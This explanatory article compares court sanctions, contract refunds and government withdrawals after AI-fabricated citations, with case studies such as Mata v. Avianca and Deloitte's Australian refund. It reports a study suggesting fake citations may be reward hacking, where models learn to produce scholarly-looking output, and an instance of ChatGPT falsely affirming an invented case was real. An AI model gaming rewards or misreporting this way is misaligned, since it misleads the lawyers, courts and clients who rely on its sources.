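# Remedies for AI fabrication in courts, contracts and government compared

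## What AI fabrication is and how institutions respond to it

An AI fabrication is a source, quotation or fact that an AI system made up and that a person or organization then presented as real. Courts often call it a hallucination, the general word for fluent but false output from a language model. Since 2023, fabrications have appeared in court filings, consultants' reports and government documents. Courts have punished lawyers for them, clients have asked for refunds, and governments have withdrawn or corrected their documents.

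In July 2025 a federal court in Colorado fined the lawyers in *Coomer v. Lindell* $6,000 over a filing that cited four cases that do not exist. The filing also misquoted two cases and misrepresented five, according to Charlotin, a French lawyer and scholar who keeps a database of such rulings.

In June 2026 the consultancy KPMG withdrew one of its reports on AI after the bank UBS, Britain's National Health Service and others said that the report's claims about them were untrue. GPTZero, which makes AI-detection software, attributed the errors to AI (Constantin, 2026, *KPMG pulled its AI report*).

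In May 2025 the US government's "Make America Healthy Again" (MAHA) commission published an assessment of childhood disease that cited four nonexistent papers. The assessment was intended as a scientific basis for health policy. The news outlet NOTUS exposed the false citations, and the government then replaced them with other sources, as Tuquero (2025) reported for the fact-checking site PolitiFact.

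### Why language models invent sources

A language model learns in two stages, and Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace false output to both. In pretraining, the model comes to approximate the statistical distribution of a very large body of text. Kalai and colleagues compare this with an easier task, sorting plausible statements into valid ones and errors, and prove a lower bound:

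err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

In this formula, err is the share of the model's output that is false, and err_iiv is the model's error rate when its own probabilities are used to sort valid statements from false ones. |V| and |E| count the valid and the false statements, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. The term |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right, and δ is usually small after pretraining. When both are small, the model's rate of false output is at least about twice its sorting error rate. Sorting fails on facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

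Bibliographic details, like birthdays, are largely arbitrary. A paper's subject doesn't determine its volume number or third author, and if the paper is seldom cited, the training text may include those details once or never.

In post-training, developers adjust the model with examples and feedback, often to reduce such errors. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests undermine this effort. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that always guesses outscores one that admits uncertainty.

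Models' errors with references fit this account fairly well. For *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026), Topaz, Zhang and colleagues asked models without web search to supply a reference missing from a biomedical passage. In 55.4% of 24,518 responses, the title matched no paper in any of four indexes; for the five models released in 2026, the figure was 35.3%. When a model named a real paper with a working identifier, the journal was correct 97.1% of the time and the author list 51.7% of the time. In the incorrect lists, the first author was typically right and the coauthors were invented. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate, 10.2%, and declined about half of the requests.

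Professionals seldom ask a model for a bare reference, though. They ask for a text with sources in it. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, measured what that request does. Naboulsi pre-registered the work, which means fixing the hypotheses and the analysis before querying any model. The 900 questions covered US federal case law, scientific literature and medicine. A third of them had well-known real sources, a third had real but obscure ones, and a third had no correct source at all. The models were twelve open-weight checkpoints: three model families, each saved at four stages from the raw "base" model to the finished release. Every checkpoint answered every question under four prompts:

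- the plain question;
- a request for at least two citations;
- a statement that admitting uncertainty is better than a wrong citation;
- a request for a longer answer that did not mention sources.

This gave 43,200 answers. Software looked up each citation in bibliographic and legal databases, and an AI judge with web search rechecked those the lookup had not confirmed.

In post-trained models, asking for citations raised the share of answers with at least one fabrication from 34.2% to 73.7%. With the prompt for longer answers, the share was about 45%, so length explains only part of the rise. In base models, asking for citations lowered the share from 9.0% to 0.8%, largely because they mostly stopped citing anything. When Naboulsi added three more checkpoints, the rise in post-trained models was similar (35.2% to 74.9%), but the one base model among the three behaved like a post-trained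 model.

The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. The analysis as registered showed a rise from 31.7% to 57.2%, before a correction for citations that the lookup had wrongly accepted as real. One person labelled all the citations used to validate the judge, and about one in five of the judge's "fabricated" verdicts in that check was wrong. The study included no closed frontier models and no models with web search.

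The cause is also uncertain. Naboulsi's hypothesis was reward hacking, in which training rewards answers that look scholarly and the model learns to produce them. Consistent with this, a simple scorer using only surface features rated the finished models' answers higher in 86% of pairs, almost entirely because of the number of citations. But the registered prediction that fabrication would rise most steeply for obscure sources failed, and Naboulsi concedes that plain instruction-following could produce the same results. Whichever explanation is right, a law firm or ministry that asks models of this kind for sources is more likely to get false ones.

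### Why readers miss them

The false references in the MAHA assessment had correct formatting, reputable journals and realistic digital object identifiers (DOIs, the permanent codes that publishers assign to articles). *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) explains why fabricated references look real. A model working from memory combines author names, venues and technical terms that often occur together in a field, and reference formats are rigid enough to imitate perfectly. The names are often those of real people, as with the fake studies in a Deloitte health report for a Canadian province, described in *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025). *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of computing-education papers, found a reference with a real title and the correct venue whose listed authors were all wrong, though all were prominent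 scholars in the field. A reader who relies on recognising names will tend to accept such a reference.

Expert readers do little better. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) classified 100 fabricated citations from 53 papers accepted by the AI conference NeurIPS in 2025. Three to five researchers had reviewed each paper. Sixty-six of the citations were complete inventions and 27 mixed real and false details. Four had a working identifier that led to a different paper, so a reviewer who clicked the link would have seen a real article.

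Ansari thinks the fakes got through because each defeats several checks at once. The survey by Xu and colleagues suggests a simpler reason, that few people check. Among its 94 respondents, 76.7% of reviewers said they do not inspect references thoroughly, and 41.5% of authors admitted to copying reference entries without checking them. Checking is also slow. Xu's team needed 16 people and about a month to go through 2,530 suspect citations.

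Spot checks can easily miss fabrications, which are usually scattered among genuine references. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audited 111 million references and found many papers with a few bad ones, rather than a few papers full of them. *The Next National Security Challenge Is Research Integrity*, from Stanford's security-research centre CISAC, gives a count of 26 incorrect footnotes out of 492 in a report by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. A check of ten of those footnotes at random would find no errors about 58% of the time.

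### Kinds of citation error

These documents contain three kinds of false citation. An invented source does not exist. A misquoted source exists but does not contain the quoted words. An unsupportive source exists but does not say what the writer cites it for. One brief can contain all three. For example, Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* lists ten fabricated cases, one false quotation and seven misrepresentations for *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 New York case.

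Ordinary human error overlaps with these. People misspell names, copy wrong page numbers, cite links that later die, and often misreport what they have read. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) pooled 46 studies of medical writing published between 1984 and 2022. It found that 16.9% of references did not fully support the claim attached to them, and that 8.0% seriously misrepresented the source. The rate did not improve over the decades. A real source that does not support its claim is therefore poor evidence that anybody used AI.

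An invented title is better evidence, though people also cited nonexistent works before chatbots. Zhao and colleagues therefore treat the share of references up to late 2022 that no database could match as the normal error rate and count only the excess, about 147,000 references for 2025 in four large collections of papers. For web links, *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) uses web archives to separate pages that have disappeared from pages that never existed.

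Studies differ on where ordinary error ends and fabrication begins. Topaz and colleagues count a real paper with invented coauthors as verifiable but inaccurate, while Naboulsi counts a real title joined to another work's authors as fabricated, so published rates are not directly comparable. The label also matters to whoever has to answer for the document. The White House press secretary attributed the MAHA errors to "formatting issues", which describes ordinary error but not the citation of four papers that do not exist.

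### The duty to verify

The duty to verify is the obligation to confirm that sources exist and say what the writer claims, before others rely on them. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* reports that Florida's court rules now state the duty in nearly those terms, requiring verification that the authorities named in a filing "exist and are accurately cited". Confirming that a source exists usually takes one search, but checking whether it supports a claim takes reading and often some expertise.

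Buying a specialist tool does not fulfill the duty. UNC Law Library cites error rates of 17% to 33% for legal research systems that search a case database before they answer.

### What a remedy can do

A remedy is what an institution does after someone finds a fabrication. It can deter, compensate, correct the record or change procedure, but most remedies do only one or two of these.

Deterrence works on the person punished (specific deterrence) and on everyone who hears about the punishment (general deterrence). It usually takes the form of a sanction, a penalty that a court or professional regulator imposes on a lawyer or litigant. Law360's *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use* covers a Florida appeal in which the court found at least 46 hallucinations in a lawyer's filings, fined the lawyer and referred the lawyer to the bar.

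Compensation goes to whoever bore the cost. A New York federal judge ordered an attorney to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the attorney's false citations, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. Under a contract, the equivalent is a refund of part or all of the fee for defective work. Ansari mentions an A$98,000 refund by Deloitte.

A public body can correct the record by withdrawing (formally retracting) a document, as South Africa did with its draft AI policy, or by replacing it with a corrected version, as ENISA and the US government did.

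Procedural changes are meant to prevent fabrication in future documents. Under a certification rule, such as Florida's, a filer or supplier must state that the sources have been checked. A disclosure rule requires only a statement that AI was used.

The table compares the three settings. Its last row is based on cases that became public, so it omits every fabrication that a colleague or client caught and quietly removed.

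| | Courts | Contracts | Government documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who answers to whom | Lawyers, and litigants without a lawyer, to the judge; lawyers also to their regulator | The supplier to the paying client | The issuing body to ministers, legislators and the public |
| Legal basis | Procedural rules, such as Rule 11 in US federal courts, under which a signature vouches for reasonable inquiry; rules of professional conduct | The terms of the contract and the general law on defective work | Mostly political accountability and the body's own publication standards |
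| What the institution can take away | Money, the case itself, the licence to practise | Part or all of the fee; future work | The document's official standing; the reputation of those responsible |
| Who usually finds the error | Opposing lawyers or the judge | Outside readers, including organisations that the report names | Journalists and outside researchers |

### Four views of who must check

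These practices reflect four views of who must check AI output, and when. Courts hold that the person who signs a document vouches for its contents, so the signer must check them and should face a penalty for failing to. In contracts, the responsibility falls on the supplier, who sold the work as sound and should return the money if it was not. For government documents, it falls on the issuing body, which should withdraw what it cannot support and explain publicly how the error got in. The fourth view relies on certificates, disclosure and automated checks before publication, so that fewer false sources reach readers.

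They divide partly over how people respond to penalties and partly over who is able to check the sources. Penalties make sense if people who hear about them then check more carefully, but whether they do is an open question. A signer can read the sources but may not see the draft until an hour before the deadline. In a Delaware case reported in Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, the magistrate judge found that three attorneys had broken conduct rules but sanctioned only two, sparing the local counsel, who had received the brief at the last minute. An opponent has a stronger motive to check. Software can look up every reference, but finding a source does not show that it supports the claim.

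None of the four holds the tool's maker primarily responsible. A California lawyer who used Lexis+ AI told the court that the vendor advertised "hallucination-free legal citations", but Charlotin records that the lawyer still received a monetary sanction and a referral to the bar.

If a report's conclusion is sound, it is not obvious whom a false footnote has harmed or what the issuer owes them. All four views also assume that somebody could have read the document before it took effect. It is unclear who that would be in an agentic deployment, where an AI system files, sends or pays with little or no human review of each step.

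## Making the signer answer: court sanctions on lawyers

Before chatbots appeared, courts already had a rule that whoever signs a document is responsible for its contents, and that rule covers fabrications. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, gave one of the fullest statements of how the rule applies in *LNU v. Blanche* (2026). A lawyer or party must sign every brief filed there, and the court held that by signing, a lawyer attests to having read the cited authorities and found them real and accurately described. The lawyer breaches this duty by signing and filing the brief, so it generally doesn't matter whether a false citation came from a chatbot, a junior colleague or the signer.

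Holding the signer responsible means judges don't have to decide whether a lawyer used AI, which is hard to prove. Sharp (2025), in *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey*, describes an English barrister who cited five nonexistent cases and denied using AI. The first judge could not tell whether the denial was true. He still found the conduct improper, because the barrister had put the cases into a court document without caring whether they existed.

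The duty to verify also stays with the signer when somebody else does the work. In *LNU*, law graduates without licences wrote the legal arguments, and the firm's two attorneys admitted that they did not normally check the citations. They pointed out that the firm banned AI and told its writers to check their own work, but the judges did not accept this as an excuse. Sharp applies the same principle to AI, putting a lawyer who uses it for research in the same position as one who relies on a trainee or an internet search.

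More fundamentally, judges sanction lawyers for fabrication because they decide cases largely on what the parties put in front of them, and they have to be able to trust the lawyers' account of the law. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 New York case, Judge Castel listed the harms that fake rulings cause. Opponents spend money exposing them, other cases wait, the client may lose genuine arguments, and real judges' names appear on rulings they never made. He added that a future litigant might defy a genuine ruling by pretending to doubt that it is authentic.

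Fake cases also spread easily. The lawyers defending the *Mata* attorneys accidentally listed three of them as authorities in their own brief, though they caught the mistake. In *LNU*, the government's answering brief did not flag the fakes.

### How a US court imposes a sanction

Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure covers most civil filings in the federal trial courts. Any lawyer or self-represented litigant who signs, files, submits or later argues from a paper certifies that its legal contentions rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it. They certify this to the best of their knowledge, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances".

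A weak argument does not break the rule, but Castel reasons that a fake opinion is not existing law and so cannot support any argument. The rule also covers arguments made after filing, so a lawyer who learns that a citation is false and leaves it in place can be sanctioned for that too.

The procedure depends on who starts it. An opponent must serve a motion for sanctions on the lawyer and wait 21 days before filing it. During this "safe harbour", the lawyer can avoid a sanction under the rule by withdrawing or correcting the paper. If the lawyer does neither, the judge considers whether the conduct was objectively unreasonable.

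A judge who acts without a motion issues an order to show cause, which describes the conduct and directs the lawyer to explain why it did not break the rule. The lawyer has no safe harbour, and the judge is accuser, fact-finder and sentencer at once, so the federal appeals court for New York requires a finding of subjective bad faith. Carelessness does not meet that standard, but it is enough that the lawyer consciously avoided the truth, knowing a citation was very probably false and choosing not to find out.

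A sanction under Rule 11 must go no further than needed to deter the lawyer and others in a similar position. The judge can order training, some other step, or a penalty paid to the court. The judge can make the lawyer pay the opponent's legal fees only if the opponent filed a motion and the payment is needed for deterrence. An opponent who files no motion gets nothing under the rule, however much time the fakes wasted. The lawyer's firm shares responsibility unless the circumstances are exceptional.

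Judges also have an inherent power to punish abuse of the court's process, which also requires bad faith. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), the judge used it against Rudy Renfer, a former federal prosecutor who had filed an AI-drafted brief with fabricated quotations and misstated holdings. A separate rule lets appeals courts fine, suspend or disbar lawyers for "conduct unbecoming" a member of the court's bar. Any of these courts can also refer a lawyer to the state bar, which handles licences to practise.

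None of this procedure mentions AI. In 2024 the Fifth Circuit, the appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, considered a special rule for AI-assisted filings and dropped it, concluding that the existing rules were enough.

### Mata v. Avianca

*Mata* was the first high-profile case of this kind in the US federal courts. Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, alleging that a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight from El Salvador to New York. In January 2023 Avianca asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that Mata had sued too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, had about 30 years' experience, all of it in state courts, and had no right to appear in the federal court now hearing the case, so a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the filings while Schwartz continued to do the work.

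Schwartz's firm had limited access to federal cases through its research service, so he turned to ChatGPT, which he took for a kind of super search engine. When he asked it to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the time limit, it replied with general statements and no cases. He then asked for case law, specific holdings and more cases, and ChatGPT made them up. He never had the full text of any of them. LoDuca signed the resulting brief under penalty of perjury on 1 March, having reviewed it for style but read none of the cases.

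Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers told the court in a reply that they could not find most of the cases, and listed seven of the missing ones. LoDuca forwarded the reply to Schwartz without reading it, and neither man withdrew the brief. The judge also searched for the cases, and in April he ordered LoDuca to produce the decisions. LoDuca got an extension by saying that he was on vacation, when it was actually Schwartz who was away.

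On 25 April LoDuca filed an affidavit that Schwartz had written and attached the text ChatGPT had generated for the decisions. "Varghese" began as a claim over the death of George Varghese but became a complaint by Anish Varghese about an overbooked flight, and another decision cited itself as precedent.

In early May the judge ordered LoDuca to show cause. Schwartz first admitted on 25 May that the cases came from ChatGPT. He attached screenshots in which he asked ChatGPT whether "Varghese" was real and it answered that it was. At first he presented the exchange as his reason for trusting the cases, but later he said it had confirmed his suspicions.

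After a hearing in June, Castel found that both men had acted in bad faith. LoDuca had made no inquiry before signing. Schwartz had looked for "Varghese", failed to find it and kept quiet. Castel ordered them and their firm to pay a joint $5,000 penalty to the court and to write to Mata and each judge named as the author of a fake opinion. Avianca had not asked for its fees, so it received none. Castel did not order further training because the firm had already arranged some, and he did not require an apology because a forced one would not be sincere. He thought the two were unlikely to do it again.

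### The English route

English judges deal with lawyers who file fabricated citations under the *Hamid* jurisdiction, the court's inherent power to regulate its procedure and enforce lawyers' duties to it. Victoria Sharp, then president of the King's Bench Division, used it in June 2025 to decide two cases together.

In one case, a man named Ayinde was challenging Haringey council's failure to house him while it reviewed his claim to be in priority need. His barrister, Sarah Forey, who was still in training, cited the five nonexistent cases and also wrote that the council had a duty to house him, although the statute's word is "may". The council's solicitor wrote twice about the missing cases. The law centre instructing Forey sent a reply she had drafted, which called the problem "cosmetic errors" and declined to explain it.

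The council then sought a wasted costs order, which makes a lawyer pay for expense they needlessly caused someone else. The judge must find that the lawyer acted improperly, unreasonably or negligently, that this led to unnecessary costs, and that an order is just. Negligence is much easier to show than the bad faith required in *Mata*, and the money goes to the opponent instead of the court. Forey and the law centre each had to pay the council £2,000.

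Sharp's judgment lists other steps a court can take, including public criticism, striking out the case, referral to a regulator, contempt proceedings and referral to the police. Public criticism alone will rarely be enough, and referral to the regulator will usually be appropriate. Contempt carries up to two years in prison, but only if the lawyer knew the material was false or did not honestly believe it was true. The maximum sentence for perverting the course of justice is life in prison. In a case that did not involve AI, an English court jailed a barrister for 12 months for deliberately having a fake authority put before a judge.

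Forey came close to facing contempt proceedings. She denied using AI for research, then said she might have relied on summaries in search results without realising they were AI-generated. Sharp thought that Forey had either deliberately included fake cases or used AI and signed an untrue denial. Either would be contempt. The court decided not to proceed, partly because Forey was very junior and already under investigation by a regulator, and partly because questions remained about who had trained and supervised her. Sharp added that the decision was not a precedent.

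The other case was a claim for £89.4 million against a Qatari bank. The client had gathered citations, partly with AI tools, and the solicitor filed them without checking them. Eighteen of the 45 citations were to cases that do not exist. One of the fakes bore the name of the judge who was hearing the application, which Sharp took as a sign that nobody intended to deceive. The solicitor was not in contempt because he did not know the citations were false, but the court referred him to the profession's regulator.

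Rule 11 makes a firm share the penalty. English courts may also look beyond the signer. Sharp concluded that written guidance had not been enough, and warned that future hearings may examine whether managing partners and heads of chambers have made sure their lawyers understand these duties.

### Heavier penalties in 2025 and 2026

US penalties have grown since *Mata*. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, an Oregon family dispute over a winery, the plaintiffs' lawyers filed three briefs over five months with 15 fake cases and eight fabricated quotations, according to NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026). Vaquill AI's *Oregon AI Sanction* (2026) puts the cost to two lawyers at $110,204, including a $15,500 fine and $94,704 for the defendants' legal fees. The fine was roughly three times the one in *Mata*, but about 86% of the total was compensation.

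The judge also dismissed the plaintiffs' claims with prejudice, so they cannot bring them again. For the client, this may well be the greater loss. The defendants had alleged that the client, Couvrette, probably used AI to write the briefs herself. Her lawyers offered no evidence against this, and the judge wrote that the silence "speaks volumes", the ABA Journal reports. Couvrette said she would appeal.

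In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, fined Texas lawyer Heather Hersh $2,500. *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* (Elrod, 2026) lists 16 fabricated quotations and five serious misrepresentations in her reply brief. The appeal concerned sanctions against a colleague at her firm, and many of the fabricated quotations were about when judges may impose sanctions.

Hersh said that she had relied on publicly available versions of the cases. The judges searched the free databases she named and found none of the quotations, and two of her other sources turned out to be AI products. When they asked her directly, she admitted using AI but said she had used it only to organise her arguments. The judges did not believe that. In 2025 a magistrate judge had sanctioned her for recklessness in another case without fining her, and had warned that similar conduct would probably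 lead to a fine.

The Sixth Circuit, which covers Michigan, Ohio, Kentucky and Tennessee, imposed a much larger penalty in March. Bush (2026) wrote the opinion in *Whiting v. City of Athens*, which sanctioned two Tennessee lawyers. The Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog's *Sixth Circuit Sanctions Attorneys for Fake Citations* reports more than 24 fake citations. The law firm Dinsmore, in *6th Circuit Court of Appeals Issues Six-Figure Sanctions for Three AI-Hallucinated Appeals*, called the penalty the highest it had seen for such conduct. The lawyers had not acknowledged any problem with the brief and had challenged the clerk's authority to issue the show-cause order.

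In *LNU v. Blanche*, which followed in June, the main penalty was suspension. Mike Sethi had signed an asylum brief with two nonexistent cases and two quotations that did not appear in the cases cited. His colleague William Rounds noticed the nonexistent cases while preparing for oral argument. Sethi told the court that they were typographical errors. He offered replacements, such as *Udo* for "Eduardo", but these did not support the brief's arguments. At the argument, Rounds said three times that nobody had used AI, then conceded minutes later that somebody might have.

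The Ninth Circuit fined each lawyer $2,500 and suspended both from practising before it for six months, although their clients had won the appeal. For two years, every filing from their firm must state under penalty of perjury whether anyone used AI and that the signer has personally reviewed the filing.

Days later a federal judge in Mississippi removed all four lawyers from *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a fee dispute in which both sides had cited AI fabrications. Two of them are barred from appearing in that district for two years, according to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*.

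On 24 November 2026 the Ohio Supreme Court indefinitely suspended a Cleveland lawyer, Arleesha Wilson. Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) reports that Wilson cited four nonexistent cases in a suit against the city. When a federal judge asked for copies, she filed 1,395 pages of case law that did not include them. She did not admit using AI until a contempt hearing. The judge fined her $7,500, which she agreed to pay at $250 a month, but she had paid nothing by her disciplinary hearing in March 2026.

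The fabrications were only part of the case against Wilson, which covered five client matters. In one of the others, a couple won a $625,000 malpractice judgment against her over a roofing dispute. Her suspension is weak evidence that fake citations alone would get a lawyer suspended. But it illustrates why the power over licences matters, since a fine has little effect on a lawyer who doesn't pay it.

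### What makes a penalty heavier

The number of fake cases only partly explains why these outcomes differ. In *After the Hallucination*, Feldman (2026) reviewed 100 recent US cases involving lawyers, drawn from Charlotin's database. The most important factor was materiality, or how serious the original error was. Nearly every highly material error led to a serious consequence.

The next factor was the lawyer's behaviour after discovery. Serious consequences were much more common when lawyers gave misleading explanations, blamed others, or repeated the misconduct or added new errors after being alerted. They were much less common when lawyers admitted the problem promptly. Some of that difference may come from the size of the errors, because a lawyer who has made a small mistake may find it easier to admit.

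Judges' explanations of their sanctions suggest that candour affects the penalty. The Ninth Circuit said it imposed a severe penalty, including suspension, because of repeated failures of candour, and that an honest first correction might have led to a lesser one. Judge Elrod thought lesser sanctions would have been likely if Hersh had accepted responsibility. Judge Castel wrote that the record in *Mata* would look quite different if the lawyers had come clean in March or April.

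Courts give candour so much weight because concealing an error is a separate offence. Failing to read a case is usually careless, but a lawyer who knowingly passes off an invented case as a typing error is making a false statement to the judge, which the rules of professional conduct forbid. The Ninth Circuit therefore requires the lawyer to correct the citation, notify the court and the opponent immediately, say what kind of error it was, and disclose that it came from AI. In another case, Sethi had listed two hallucinated citations only as "errors" and supplied real ones, which the judges held was not enough. A lawyer who does not know how an error arose should say so.

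This emphasis is in slight tension with the theory that a lawyer who signs a filing is responsible for checking it. If courts punish the cover-up most harshly, a lawyer could conclude from these rulings that confessing quickly matters more than checking.

The Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026) is a warning against that conclusion. Steven Howe, a court-appointed lawyer, was appealing a drug offender's sentence. The judges grew suspicious when they saw that his brief's file name was "CoCounsel Skill Results", since CoCounsel is a legal AI product. They found three invented quotations attributed to real sources. The brief also claimed that the court had reversed a longer sentence in an earlier case, when the court had actually upheld that sentence.

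Howe answered the show-cause order on time, admitted everything and accepted full responsibility. He had no disciplinary record in 40 years of practice. The judges thanked him for his candour, then removed him from the case, refused him payment for the appeal, and sent the matter to their chief judge for possible discipline and to the Kentucky bar. They did not fine him. Candour may reduce the punishment, but the judges stressed the harm done: new counsel had to start the briefing again at public expense, and Howe's client, who could not afford a lawyer, had to wait longer for a decision.

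### The problem of unpredictable outcomes

Critics can fairly object that similar mistakes lead to very different results, and some lawyers pay nothing. Law360's *Sanctions Imposed For Canceled Deposition But Not For Fake Case Citation* (2026) reports that the judge in a California employment case declined to impose a sanction for an alleged fake citation after the plaintiff's lawyer promptly corrected the brief. A federal judge in Maine ordered only new procedures at the lawyer's firm and a course on AI, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lawyer Who Misused AI Issued Non-Monetary Sanctions by Judge* (2026).

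A California judge held that even one instance of fake citations warrants a sanction, and ordered the lawyer to pay $1,001 and take a continuing legal education course, as Mealey's reported in *Attorney Hit With $1,001 Sanction, CLE For Fake Citations* (2026). California lawyers must report most sanctions of $1,000 or more to the state bar, which probably explains the amount. The court in *Gardner v. Combs* (2025) surveyed earlier rulings and found fines of $1,000 to $6,000.

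Two Oregon cases involving similar fabrications led to very different penalties. Hoodline's *Salem Lawyer Slammed With $10K After AI Cooks Up Fake Cases* (2026) reports that Bill Ghiorso signed an appeal brief with 15 fabricated citations and nine invented quotations, nearly the same numbers as in *Couvrette*. The state appeals court ordered him to pay $10,000, about an eleventh of what the *Couvrette* lawyers owed.

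Much of that gap is explained by the opponents' fees, without which the comparison is $10,000 against $15,500, and by the lawyers' conduct in *Couvrette*. Their fabrications were spread over three briefs, and they passed up several chances to explain them. Ghiorso did offer an explanation. According to ABA Journal's *Opinion fining lawyer $10,000 for citing hallucinated cases*, he said his office used AI to outline the arguments, and when staff found little support in legal databases, they copied citations from what looked like legitimate analysis in a web search.

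Other differences are harder to justify. The Fifth Circuit fined Hersh $2,500 despite 21 errors in one brief, an earlier sanction and repeated evasive answers. Sethi and Rounds, two California lawyers who were also evasive, received the same fine plus six months' suspension. Howe was candid and had a clean record, but he lost the case and his pay and faced possible discipline. The harm to Howe's client explains part of the difference in his treatment, but not why Sethi and Rounds were punished more heavily than Hersh.

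Some variation in sanctions is deliberate, because a judge applying Rule 11 should choose the least severe sanction that will deter, and that depends on the person. The variation is still a problem for general deterrence, because lawyers can't easily predict the sanction for filing an unchecked brief, though they can predict that lying to the judge will make matters worse.

The size of the fine may matter less than who hears about it. Castel considered the publicity around *Mata* when he set the penalty. Sethi and Rounds had to send the order against them to their clients, opposing counsel and the presiding judge in each of their pending cases.

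## Making the supplier pay: refunds and contract terms

On the contractual view, a supplier must check the work it sells. A client who finds invented sources in a report it paid for can therefore ask for a refund without anyone deciding whether the supplier behaved badly.

The best argument for making suppliers pay is that they control how the work is done. A consultancy chooses the staff, the tools and the time allowed for checking, while the client usually sees only drafts. The consultancy also keeps much of what AI saves, so it seems fair that it should pay for the errors. Tom Cooper, a business professor at Memorial University, told The Canadian Press that language models can save contractors time and money, and that governments should expect better reports in return (*Newfoundland and Labrador overhauls procurement after report errors thought to be AI*).

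A refund also avoids the questions about state of mind that the judges considered in *Mata* and *Ayinde*. The supplier can pay without admitting misconduct, so both sides have a reason to settle quickly.

### The Deloitte report in Australia

The best publicly documented refund is Deloitte's to Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, which later released letters and emails about it under freedom of information law. On 23 December 2024 the department hired Deloitte to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, the system that penalises welfare recipients who miss appointments or other obligations. Deloitte was to check the system's code against legislation and policy, then deliver a statement of assurance and a final report. According to CFO Dive, the government's procurement site originally valued the contract at about A$440,000.

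The department had a small warning before delivery. On 1 July 2025, three days before the date on the final report, an official sent Deloitte a list of "formatting issues" in the draft, including broken links in 11 footnotes. Most of the links just had a stray space, but three led to "page not found" errors.

Seven weeks later, on 22 August, a journalist from the *Australian Financial Review* sent the department a list of errors that a welfare academic had noticed. TechRadar's *Deloitte forced to refund Aussie government after admitting it used AI* credits Christopher Rudge of the University of Sydney with identifying the use of AI. Deloitte's report cited two books attributed to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who confirmed that neither existed, and an article attributed to Carolyn Adams that nobody could find. It also cited a real article by Terry Carney under the wrong title. Tania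 Rishniw, a deputy secretary at the department, asked Deloitte for an answer by the end of the day.

Deloitte's first explanation made the problem sound minor. In a draft press statement, which it asked the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations to approve, it wrote that "a few titles did not fully match the corresponding sources". The department declined to approve or comment on it. That evening Deloitte sent a letter with corrected references, which is in a second set of papers from the department. Six footnotes to one of the invented Crawford books now cited a chapter she had written with two colleagues. Deloitte replaced the invented Adams article, supposedly about social security, with a real one about the office of the Australian Information Commissioner. Both replacements were different works, so the error was more than mismatched titles.

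Deloitte also assured the department that the errors were confined to the footnotes and reference list. Five days later the journalist pointed out that the report quoted a judge in *Amato*, a 2019 case about an automated welfare debt, and cited paragraphs 25 and 26 of an order. The order has no such paragraphs, and the quotation doesn't appear anywhere in it. Officials checked each of the report's references and marked it as accurate or in need of review. They couldn't find several of the sources, and one entry swapped the first names of two accounting scholars.

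In a letter of 2 September, Deloitte explained how AI had caused the errors to the Department of Finance, which was considering whether the matter was a "significant event" under the agreement covering the contract. Deloitte described two uses of AI, only one of which the employment department had known about. The employment department had agreed in advance to a ChatGPT-based set of tools, run on the department's own cloud account, for analysing the computer code. At the end of the project, Deloitte's staff also used ChatGPT and MyAssist, an in-house platform running GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, to shorten a summary of *Amato* and to complete and format the citations. For the citations, they supplied a source list, the draft citations and an instruction to follow the style guide. Staff reviewed the output and corrected some errors, but missed others.

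Deloitte had told the finance department that Rishniw's department knew "the nature and cause of the errors". In her reply on 8 September, Rishniw wrote that nobody had told her department AI was the cause, and asked Deloitte to correct the record. She also asked for a public statement of the corrections and immediate repayment of the final instalment, A$97,587.11 including tax.

On 26 September, after a review directed by its chief risk officer, Deloitte sent corrected versions. It had changed citations, rewritten the *Amato* summary, edited some of the prose and added the code-analysis tools to the methodology. In describing the changes, Deloitte did not mention adding anything about the tools used for citations. It maintained that the findings were unaffected, which Rudge disputed.

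The finance department confirmed the refund at a Senate hearing on 8 October, less than seven weeks after the journalist's first enquiry. It also said it had learned of the errors from the media, according to the Australian Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte's unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025). On 14 October Joanne Gorton, Deloitte Australia's chief executive, wrote to the employment department's secretary. In Deloitte's *Apology* (2025), she accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed".

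### What the refund measured

Deloitte repaid A$97,587, including tax, of its A$440,000 fee. If the fee figure also includes tax, the refund was about 22% of the fee and Deloitte kept roughly A$342,000. If the fee figure excludes tax, the share refunded is closer to 20%.

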